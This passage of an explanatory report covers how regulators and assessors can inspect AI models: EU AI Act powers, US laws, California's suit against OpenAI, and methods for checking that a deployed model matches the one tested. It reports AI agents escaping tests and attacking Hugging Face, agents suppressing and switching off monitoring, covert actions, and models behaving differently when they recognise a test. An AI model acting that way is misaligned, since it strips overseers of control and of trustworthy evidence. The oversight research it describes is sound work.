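The risk of leaks is a better reason for OpenAI's caution. Assessors may take what they learn to a competitor, either deliberately or by changing jobs. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the same year, so its staff have seen confidential material from several direct rivals. Hackers could also attack the assessor. In August METR disclosed two security incidents, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems. It believed they had not reached any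 sensitive information.

Company laptops and escorts reduce these risks, but assessors still need information that companies want to keep secret. Older inspectorates mostly avoided this conflict. The inspectors at Votkinsk and Resende could answer their main questions without learning how to build a missile or a centrifuge. To determine whether training encouraged a model to deceive its developer, assessors need to know the training data, the scoring and the order in which the company applied them, which are the details a competitor would most like to copy. A person familiar with the discussions told Reuters that this overlap was a key sticking point and led to disputes and redactions.

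Apollo's agreement with OpenAI lets the company withhold information to protect its intellectual property, for security reasons, or when providing the information is technically infeasible. Apollo has said that its two reports will list the questions it could not assess. If the list includes most of the questions about training, OpenAI will have protected its secrets but kept Apollo from fully testing the claim it was asked to test.

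## Can the law compel AI companies to admit inspectors?

European Union law can compel AI companies to admit inspectors. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to demand access to an AI model and fine a company that refuses. It has not announced such a demand, and its AI Office, which supervises the companies, has so far sent them written questions. American states have mostly told companies to publish safety plans or hire auditors, and the British and American government institutes that test AI models still rely on the companies' agreement.

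### The EU's powers, article by article

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for *general-purpose AI models*, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Four articles matter most for access.

Under *Article 91*, the European Commission can ask for the records that the Act requires a company to keep, and for any other information it needs to check compliance. With each request, the Commission must state a purpose and a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The company still chooses what to send, much like the salesman in Milgrom's model, who could conceal facts but not lie. Unlike the salesman, the company can be fined for concealment if the Commission can tell that something is missing.

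The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office examine the model itself, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. The Office can do this if the documents were not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate an EU-wide risk, for example after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. The Commission can then ask for access through an API (an interface for sending a model questions and receiving its answers) or by other technical means, including source code.

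Source code alone would not show much about a model's behaviour, which depends mostly on its weights. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) filled this gap in July. It lets the European Commission ask for the weights, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a conversation. The Commission can also ask for every level of access the company gives its own employees. It can make the company switch off any logging of the evaluators' activity, so that their questions don't reveal what they suspect. The Commission sets the deadline case by case.

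None of this covers private interviews with staff or surprise visits to offices, although EU competition officials can search a company's premises without warning. As a partial substitute, the AI Office has an anonymous inbox for engineers, contractors and other insiders. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), they can answer follow-up questions without revealing who they are. After the autumn's dismissals, OpenAI's staff might prefer this to talking to an assessor in the office. But the AI Office has to wait for insiders to come forward and cannot choose whom to ask.

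Under Article 93, the Commission can tell a company to comply or to reduce a serious risk. In extreme cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) explains. Under the July regulation it can also act before formal proceedings begin, and keep a model off the market if the danger is urgent and there is initial evidence of a breach.

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets a maximum fine of 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and lists failure to give access as one of the grounds. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. It might decide to pay if it expected an inspection to reveal something worse. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that an order to stop using a system until its provider can prove compliance could hurt more than a fine. The Commission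 can impose either penalty itself, whereas the IAEA needs the votes of other governments.

### Who may inspect, and what a company can contest

Commission staff can carry out an evaluation, or the Commission can appoint outside experts through an open call, from its scientific panel or by ordinary procurement. The company has no say in the selection, unlike in the arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic.

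Finding independent experts may be difficult, however. When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it has to consider any contracts the expert has had with the company, or with any other AI provider, over at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo Research, which know the most about working inside these companies, both have recent agreements with them. The rule does not automatically disqualify either organization, but if the Commission applied it strictly, it would have to rely on people with little experience of the systems they were inspecting.

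A company can object to an expert, but it cannot reject one as a state can reject an IAEA inspector. The Commission may end an appointment if the company proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert does not meet the criteria. The company can also ask for more time if it gives reasons. Before fining a company, the Commission must show it the preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages. The company's outside lawyers and technical experts can usually read the full file, including other firms' confidential documents, but they cannot pass those documents on to the company. The EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

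The most important dispute is about which models the Act covers. It excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute the Act's scope because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official says that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model escapes the test and affects the EU market.

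That reading seems sensible, but it leaves a gap. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes a power to evaluate models before release. If the official is right, the AI Office may have trouble using that power on an experimental model that has stayed inside the company, which is where Apollo Research thinks some of the worst risks arise. No court has ruled on the question.

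### What the Commission has done since August

In the months before its powers began, the Commission depended on companies to offer access to their models. OpenAI offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not led to a similar offer. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no legal power to demand anything, was then the only European authority that had tested Mythos.

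The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. According to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed in October that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms were among the recipients.

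On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their escaped agents, asking how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. The companies must by law report such incidents, and Virkkunen said they had done so. But she told reporters in Lisbon that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. The AI Office cannot ask for the records of an incident that nobody has noticed.

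The European Commission is also building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself. On 27 November it invited experts to a January workshop on embedded evaluations. Its *Call for participants* includes questions about how long assessors should stay, who should settle disputes about scope, and when a company may redact a report. The AI Office evidently has not decided how it would use the employee-level access it can already demand.

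Politics may also slow enforcement. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that President Trump warned the EU would pay "a very big price" after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research and advocacy group, argued that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in late November campaigners were still urging EU leaders to support full enforcement. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and written questions are the usual first step, but the Commission is not obliged to take the next one.

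### The code of practice and its exceptions

Virkkunen described testing by outside experts as an obligation under the AI Act. The Act requires companies to evaluate their most capable models and to try to make them misbehave, but it doesn't specify that outsiders must do this. A voluntary code of practice from 2025, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, commits them more clearly to outside testing. Soares lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

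Under that chapter, companies have qualified independent evaluators test a model for the most serious risks, in addition to their own tests. After release, they also give some outside evaluators free access to the most capable version, its chain of thought, and a version with the fewest safeguards.

A company can test a new model before release without outside evaluators in two cases. One is when the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The other is when the company searched early for evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody suitable. In that case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

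The second exception is reasonable while there are so few evaluators, but a company can make it easier to use by offering evaluators unattractive terms. The first is more troubling because the company itself compares the two models. If it misjudges the new model's safety, it may skip the test that would have shown the mistake. The AI Office can question the company's reasoning, but it will usually rely on the company's own account.

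### American state laws: access or a duty to hire?

| Law or bill | What it requires | Does an outsider get access? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Independent audits every year from 2028 | An auditor does, for the purposes of the audit |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety plans and incident reports, from January 2027 | No |
| California's SB 813 (2025 text) | Nothing compulsory, but companies could seek certification | A certifier would, if the company applied |
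| California's AB 1405 (2025 text) | Registration and conduct rules for AI auditors | No |

Illinois comes closest to compulsory inspection, but its law creates a duty to have an audit rather than a public right to inspect. As in financial auditing, the company hires the auditor and the two agree on the work. An auditor who does not get the necessary records can refuse to give a clean opinion. This is a real threat if investors or regulators will notice, but a weaker one if the company can quietly switch to a less demanding auditor the next year. The audit standard also matters, because an audit that only checks whether a company followed its own safety plan can give a good result to a company with a poor plan.

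New York relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours to the state, which is setting up an office for them in its financial regulator. The state will learn only what the companies know and choose to classify as an incident. California has had a similar law, SB 53, since January 2026. Companies there must also state how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but they can comply by truthfully reporting that none did.

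The two California bills deal with certifiers and auditors. Under the 2025 text of SB 813, the state would approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would get some protection in lawsuits over harm their models caused. A certifier could require access as a condition of certification, but a company that objected could forgo the certificate. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with a state agency and avoid certain conflicts of interest. That would help a law like Illinois's work better, but auditors would still need someone to give them access.

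### Arrangements without legal force

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Each company can choose its own auditor and decide what that auditor sees.

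American consumer law forbids companies to mislead the public, so a company that advertised an independent audit while keeping the auditor away from the relevant systems could face a claim for deception. The claim would concern only what the company said, so a company can avoid that risk by promising less.

The British and American government institutes also rely on agreements with companies for access to models. Britain founded what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, as part of a government department. Its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. Neither institute seems to have gained a statutory right to demand access to a model since then. The British government's AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no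 bill on the most advanced models, and a week later a parliamentary committee called for a comprehensive AI law.

### How a lawsuit can obtain internal documents

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. His office says the company misled the public and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The state is suing under a law against unfair and fraudulent business practices, and argues that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

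The state began collecting evidence before it sued. In October, Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a formal demand for evidence that a court can enforce. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are cases the company itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Even so, they go well beyond the single incident in the summer inquiry.

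The lawsuit gives the state access to *discovery*, in which each side can demand evidence from the other. Bonta's lawyers can ask for emails, test records and the Slack messages that none of OpenAI's November assessors can read. They can question the company in writing and its employees in person, and both have to answer under oath. California's rules also let them ask to inspect or test the company's property. OpenAI can object that a demand is too broad, or that it covers confidential legal advice. If the two sides can't agree, a judge decides, and can punish a party that disobeys, in the worst cases by ruling against it.

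Outsiders may see little of this for a long time. Judges often let companies hand over trade secrets on condition that the other side keeps them confidential. In California, documents that the parties use to argue the case are public unless the judge seals them, but a settlement could end the case before that stage. Discovery also starts from a suspected wrong, so it suits an investigation of what managers knew in July but is much less useful for checking a model that the company plans to release next week.

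The financial penalties look small. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 for each of the two named defendants, but it could count them differently. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and it wants a court order changing how the company works, which would matter more.

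OpenAI says California's suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesman also points to the technical and independent reports the company has published since the attack (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the state's claims.

### The case for voluntary access

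Bonta's complaint uses some of OpenAI's own disclosures against it, including an October report that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. This illustrates one of the better arguments for voluntary access. Anything a company tells a regulator may become evidence, so its lawyers will advise it to say as little as the law allows, but it can speak openly to an assessor who has no power to fine it.

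Voluntary arrangements have also produced the deepest access so far. No law required Anthropic to give METR employee-level access. Companies can change such terms within weeks as they learn what works, whereas a statute that prescribed today's methods might take years to change. OpenAI has argued that there are no standards for embedded assessment yet, and the AI Office seems to agree, judging by its list of questions for January.

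Critics reply that the public then learns only what companies decide to disclose. Bonta's complaint alleges that the extent of OpenAI's violations is unknown because of the company's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations". More generally, if a company can choose the assessor, the questions and the redactions, readers cannot tell whether a short list of problems means the company is safe or the assessment was narrow.

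A legal duty doesn't solve this by itself. The companies had to report incidents to Virkkunen's office, but it still learned about some of them from the news. Compulsion matters most when a company no longer wants to cooperate. If OpenAI had ended its work with METR this autumn, METR could only have said so, but a company that shut out the AI Office during an evaluation would risk a fine of up to 3% of its turnover.

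## How can inspectors know that the system they examine is the one in use?

An inspector with a legal right to examine an AI model still needs to know that it is the model the company runs. Britain faced this problem with ordinary software in the 2010s, when a special centre examined network equipment from Huawei, a Chinese telecoms company. The centre's staff could read Huawei's source code, but they could not show that this code had produced the software running in British networks.

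### The Huawei centre in Banbury

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an arrangement between Huawei and the British government. Huawei owned the centre and employed its staff, who numbered 38 by the end of 2018. They needed the same security clearance as members of the British intelligence services, and new recruits worked under escort until they had it. From 2014 an oversight board supervised the centre. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) chaired the board, a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from the government and the telecoms industry.

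The centre had deep access. In 2018 it evaluated 39 products and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to the network operators. The accounting firm Ernst & Young checked every year whether the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters, and in 2018 found only one minor problem.

Engineers write source code, which people can read, and other programs turn it into a *binary*, the machine instructions that the equipment runs. To check that the two matched, the centre had to build a product from the source code itself, compare the result with Huawei's official version and explain any differences. It could rarely do so because Huawei's build process was disorderly. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2019) reported that the build machines contained leftovers from earlier builds, that some tools could give different results from the same code, and that components with the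 same version number differed significantly. Huawei had managed a repeatable build for one broadband product, but British operators could not install that version because it depended on other software versions that they did not have.

The board concluded that it could give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks in the long term. Its members, including a Huawei executive, agreed on the report unanimously. The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. Poor engineering had left the inspectors almost as uncertain as deception would have, although nobody had caught Huawei swapping the software.

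Ten years after the centre opened, the link between the code it inspected and the software in use was improving. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021), Huawei supplied eight product builds in 2020 that met the NCSC's standard, and promised the same for all official releases for Britain from that December. But the board saw no overall improvement that year in the quality of Huawei's software, which is a separate matter from whether inspectors had the right code. The board also complained that a contractual matter had limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined. The government had already decided to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks by 2027.

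### What has to match in an AI system

An AI company can run the weights that assessors tested and still offer a different system. It usually gives the model standing instructions, adds filters that block dangerous requests, and connects the model to tools such as a web browser. Changing any of these can alter what the system does. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) therefore recommends that evaluators report not only the model's name but also its reasoning setting, tools, safeguards and *harness* (the software that lets it carry out a task). The playbook cites a British government test in which a tenfold increase in the amount of text a model could process improved its performance on cyberattack exercises by up to 59%. Assessors who used the lower limit would have underestimated the danger, even though they tested the right weights.

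The system in use can accidentally differ from the one inspectors examine. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, describe a fault at Anthropic that made its models insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and went unnoticed for weeks. Some mismatches are probably deliberate. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, and 11 of the 24 endpoints (access points for particular models) failed an identity check.

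Most research on verifying a model's identity is written for customers who suspect a seller of substituting a cheaper model to save money. An inspector worries instead that the company will present a well-behaved model for inspection and use a more dangerous one. Inspectors can partly use the same methods, but the assumptions behind them may not hold. A seller has to make the substitution often to save much money, while a company could do harm with a hidden model that it rarely used.

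### A hash of the weights

A *cryptographic hash* is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single number in the file changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to produce a second file with the same string.

Before an assessment, the company would calculate the hash of its weights and publish it or give it to the assessors. The assessors would recalculate the hash from the file they were about to test. Later, inspectors would do the same with the file on the company's live servers, at times they chose. If the hashes matched, the weights would be the same. The company could publish the hash safely because nobody can reconstruct the model from it.

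Inspectors still have to take several things on trust. If the company's own software calculates the hash on a live server, they rely on it to read the file in use. A match on one server does not verify the others, or the instructions, filters and tools, unless the company records hashes for those as well. A hash also cannot distinguish a small change from a large one. If a company compresses its weights to run them more cheaply, the hash will be completely different even though the model may behave almost as before. Companies that often update their models would need to log each new hash and the reason for the change.

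### Proofs for a random sample of answers

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a published hash and adds a check on individual answers. An auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's. The company returns every answer with a sealed record of the numbers from which the model chose its words. The auditor reveals who they are only after receiving this record, and then asks for a proof that the numbers are close to what the model with the published hash would have produced. Like the nuclear fuel plants that file their data in the IAEA's electronic mailbox, the company has to commit to its records before it knows which ones anyone will check.

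The numbers need to match only approximately because AI models rarely repeat a calculation exactly. Karvonen and colleagues cite a study in which one model gave 80 different answers across 1,000 identical requests, even with its random choices turned off.

When Guo and colleagues substituted a much smaller model, their check flagged between 42% and 99% of individual answers, depending on the model and the type of question. When they ran the right model with less precise arithmetic, the check flagged only 1.3% to 10.3%. They put the false-alarm rate below one in 100,000, but they extrapolated this figure because they tested too few honest answers to measure it directly.

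Even a weak check works if the auditor can repeat it often enough. Suppose a company cheats on a tenth of its requests and the check catches only 1% of the false answers. An auditor who checks 3,000 answers a day and tolerates up to three alarms a day would expose the company on at least 30% of days. If the days are independent, the company's chance of going undetected for a month is less than one in 40,000.

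The sealed records slow the service by about 1% or less. Each proof takes 400 to 900 times as long to produce as the original answer, which is practical only because auditors request few proofs. The prototype produced its proofs inside a secure area of a processor, so an auditor would still have to trust the processor's manufacturer.

*Zero-knowledge proofs* avoid that dependence. They can prove that a calculation used the weights behind a published hash without revealing the weights, and *NanoZK* (2026) applies them to language models. The main obstacle has been speed. Karvonen and colleagues report that an earlier system needed 803 seconds to prove a single step of a fairly small model. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days.

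Secret checks of this kind suit a public service, where an auditor can pose as a customer. They are much harder to run on a model used only inside the company, where the auditor would have to pose as one of the company's own research agents. A company may use its most capable model internally for months before selling it.

### Comparing the answers of two interfaces

An auditor who cannot get proofs can check the answers for signs of a different model. In *API-TAIL* (2026), a method from TokenRhythm Technologies, the auditor runs a copy of the claimed model and uses it to calculate how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. Honest providers choose different settings, which make all the answers somewhat more or less surprising, so the auditor corrects for this overall shift. The auditor then counts the answers that still look unusual. A high count suggests that another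 model wrote some of the answers.

The researchers tried the test on 26 apparently honest services. The highest false-alarm rate for any one service was 6.9%, so an auditor testing that service weekly would wrongly accuse it three or four times a year. The researchers then mixed in answers from other models to see how often 200 requests would expose the substitution. These are the results for Qwen3.8-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with the settings an ordinary user would have.

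| Substitute model | 5% of answers replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous version, served by another company | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Previous version, served by Alibaba | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Related model with a different design | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Smaller related model | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 94% | 100% | 100% |

The test almost never detected the previous version when Alibaba served it, but usually detected it when another company served it. A clean result is therefore hard to interpret unless the auditor knows which substitutes the test would detect. But running the test with 200 requests costs less than $0.16 in fees and takes only two to eight minutes of computing.

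Other tests of this kind did worse. In *API-TAIL*'s comparison on short answers, two earlier methods, including the one from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), never detected a 10% substitution. The comparison may favour *API-TAIL*'s own test, because its developers ran the comparison and adapted the older methods for it. But *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) had already found that programs trained to recognise a model's writing style did no better than guessing at telling a model from a compressed copy.

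Auditors can do much better if the provider shares the *seed*, the number that fixes the model's random choices. The auditor's copy of the model should then produce almost the same words. In Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched when the provider was honest, and 300 tokens were enough to identify a heavily compressed model almost perfectly. Small changes in settings were harder to detect when the provider and the auditor used different chips. The method also needs the provider's cooperation, but auditors of commercial services usually have access only to a fixed user interface, according to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026).

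All these comparisons need a trustworthy reference. *API-TAIL* requires the claimed model's weights, which closed developers don't release. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) doesn't need them and uses at most a few hundred tokens of output, but its suggested reference is the developer's own service. That works for a customer who doubts a reseller, but an inspector who doubts the developer would be checking the service against itself. The inspector would do better to record a model's answers under controlled conditions during an assessment and later check whether the public service still matches them.

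### Hardware attestation and sealed computing

*Hardware attestation* relies on the chip running the system rather than on the system's answers. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key. When a program starts, the chip hashes it and uses the key to sign a statement containing the hash. An inspector can check the signature against the manufacturer's records, then compare the hash with that of the software they examined. If the program also hashes the weights as it loads them and adds the result to the signed statement, the inspector can link the chip to a particular model.

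Inspectors have to trust that the manufacturer designed the chip well and kept its keys safe, and that nobody with physical access has tampered with it. The hash also identifies a binary, so inspectors face the same problem as at Banbury. Unless they can build the same binary from the source code they read, they know which program is running but not what it does. Each signed statement also covers only one chip, so a company could produce accurate statements for all the chips it shows inspectors and run another model on chips it does not mention.

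The same hardware can seal off part of a computer so that even its owner cannot read what is inside. Such a *trusted execution environment* could help when a company will not hand over its weights and an assessor will not reveal the test questions. They agree on a program to run the test, and each uses attestation to check that the sealed area is running it. The company and the assessor then send in the weights and questions in encrypted form. The program runs the test and releases only the agreed result, such as a score.

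Both sides then depend on the chip and on the agreed program. The company could load a different model from the one it uses, so the assessor still needs a hash of the deployed weights. An assessor who sees only a score cannot follow up a strange answer, but a program that releases more detail may give away the company's secrets.

Guo and colleagues cite a slowdown of about 20% for this kind of secure computing on the H100, an AI chip from the American company NVIDIA. In early 2026 they wrote that only certain NVIDIA chips supported it, so companies running their models on other hardware, such as Google's chips, would face a costly redesign. Cai and colleagues also considered the approach promising, but providers would have to adopt it.

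### When the host controls the interface

Without proofs or attestation, inspectors depend on whatever interface the company gives them. If the company can tell inspectors' questions from users' questions, which is easy when it issues the inspectors' accounts, it can answer the two groups differently.

Regulators have reportedly faced a version of this problem. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) describes a 2025 Reuters investigation into scam advertisements on Meta's platforms. Reuters reported that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used in its public advertising library, ran the same searches and deleted the scams it found. The regulators would then have seen a much smaller share of scams than there was on the site as a whole.

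Theorists have mostly studied simpler systems than chatbots, such as a program that approves or rejects loan applications, which an auditor checks for equal treatment of two groups. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, prove that an auditor whose only access is an interface run by the host cannot detect manipulation if the altered answers meet the required standard. Asking more questions doesn't help, because the answers describe the interface and not the system behind it. An inspector has the same problem if the host steers every visit to a clean site.

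A host may need to alter very few answers to pass an audit. In an example from Godinot and colleagues, an auditor asks the system whether it would approve each of 400 people, 200 from each of two groups. The gap between the groups' approval rates is one percentage point above the limit. Each altered answer changes one group's rate by half a point, so the host can pass by altering two.

Auditors can respond by planting questions whose true answers they already know, perhaps because they asked them earlier as ordinary customers. Like random site visits, this works poorly when there are few violations to find. If the host falsifies two of 400 answers and cannot recognise the 20 planted questions, the chance that it falsifies at least one of them is only about 10%. Godinot and colleagues therefore propose making the host answer a much larger set of questions and commit to all its answers before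 the auditor looks up a selection. The auditor uses *private information retrieval*, a cryptographic technique that hides from the host which answers are in the selection. As with a random inspection, the host cannot concentrate its effort where the auditor will look. Godinot and colleagues prove that the host must falsify substantially more answers to hide the same unfairness, which makes it more likely to falsify a planted one.

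An auditor who knows roughly how an honest system would answer can also expose manipulation by judging whether the answers are plausible. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) warns that the auditor's expectations must be close to the truth. The host also must not know exactly what they are, or it could tailor its answers to them. Knowing what type of model the host uses can help too. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) cites earlier work in which this potentially reduced the number of questions needed. Prior knowledge is harder to get for a new general-purpose model, since nobody outside the company knows how it ought to answer.

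An independent source of data is more practical, and it does not have to be perfect. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested this on a standard set of American census data. Their simulated auditor asked 750 questions and used 127 of them to cross-check the host's answers against a second source. That source did not record people's sex, so the auditor guessed it from their names and was right 94.2% of the time. An honest host would therefore produce about seven mismatches in 127, so the auditor had to look for more than that. It detected the manipulation 70% of the time. The auditor must also estimate the error rate from outside evidence, because a host that supplies the estimate can pass off manipulation as ordinary error.

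For a public chatbot, the second source could be accounts that assessors open as ordinary customers. They can't do this for a model that only the company's staff use, so they would have to compare their results with records of internal use, which the company also controls, or with what employees tell them.

### Models that recognise a test

Test results may mislead assessors even when a company gives them exactly the system it uses, because the model may detect the test and behave differently. Matching hashes and valid attestations would not reveal this, since the weights and software are the same during testing and in use.

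The clearest evidence comes from an experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI, which Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) summarises. The researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model as it worked. When they removed remarks about possibly being in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, the result is stronger evidence than a correlation between suspicion of being tested and good behaviour. An ordinary interface would not have let them edit the model's reasoning.

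Reading a model's reasoning also misses some cases of test recognition. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of its Mythos Preview model, it found signs of unspoken recognition in 6.5% of cases, while the model's text mentioned a possible test in only 0.8%.

Recognising a test does not always change the outcome. According to OpenAI's playbook, Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 questions in a setting where high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test. The comparison samples showed no such signs. The correct answers are reassuring, but they are weaker evidence of how the model would behave without that suspicion.

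Apollo Research therefore asks for several kinds of access to a model's internals:

- The raw reasoning, and versions of the model with fewer safeguards, which may reveal tendencies that safety training has suppressed.
- The ability to train the model further, known as fine-tuning.
- The *activations*, the numbers inside the model as it produces an answer, which may show that it recognises a test even if it doesn't write this down.
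- Any tool the company has for suppressing test recognition. Anthropic used one on Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and found that some kinds of bad behaviour increased.

Apollo Research thinks outside evaluators should get the same access as a company's own evaluators, unless the company can show that they don't need it. Apollo is itself an evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but some of the best evidence for it comes from developers. OpenAI says it has made reasoning traces available to METR and Apollo Research since GPT-5. The European Commission can already demand access to a model's internals under its July regulation.

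Measurements of a model's internals need careful interpretation, because a pattern that seems to represent "this is a test" may instead represent something related, such as an unusual request. Suppressing the pattern may change other behaviour too. The measurements also usually pass through the company's own software, so assessors still need a hash or an attestation to link them to the model in use.

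## How could rival states jointly verify rules on AI?

The United States and China opened a new dialogue on the risks of AI in 2026, but neither has agreed to let the other inspect anything. Researchers have described in some detail how such inspections could work. Most of their proposals focus on AI chips, because training an advanced model takes thousands of them, running for months in buildings that use a lot of electricity.

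### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The first session was held in September as part of the two countries' regular trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). Days later, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a standing dialogue on "super intelligence", its new name for AI, and a channel for incidents. The next meeting was due by November. But Berkowitz pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

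It is also unclear whether the dialogue met again in November. China's commerce ministry had said the next round of trade talks should take place by the end of the month, but Fakti's *China voices concern to US over new trade measures* reported no date after the negotiators spoke by video on 6 November. Four days later Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the two governments were still establishing the incident channel. He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state news agency.

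Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November produced the month's main result. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should start without a person involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Chinese state media gave a more general account, in which Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to stay under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted.

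The military promise to have an officer approve strikes would be very hard to verify, because a programmer can remove that step without changing how the weapon looks from outside. The incident channel doesn't verify anything, because each government reports only what it knows and chooses to share. But it could still prevent a disaster. If an American AI agent escaped from a test and broke into Chinese hospital networks, a quick warning might persuade Beijing that this was an accident and not an attack.

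### How large is a prohibited training run?

A limit on the size of training runs would be easier to check. Suppose both countries accepted one, and China claimed that a particular data centre was complying with it. How could American inspectors test that claim?

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to prevent anyone from building AI far smarter than humans, suggests one possible limit. In it, Scher and colleagues measure a training run by the total number of calculations it takes. They would ban any run above 10^24 calculations (a one followed by 24 zeros) and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. This is strict, since by their figures the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can already download, each took four to five times as many calculations to train as the draft would allow.

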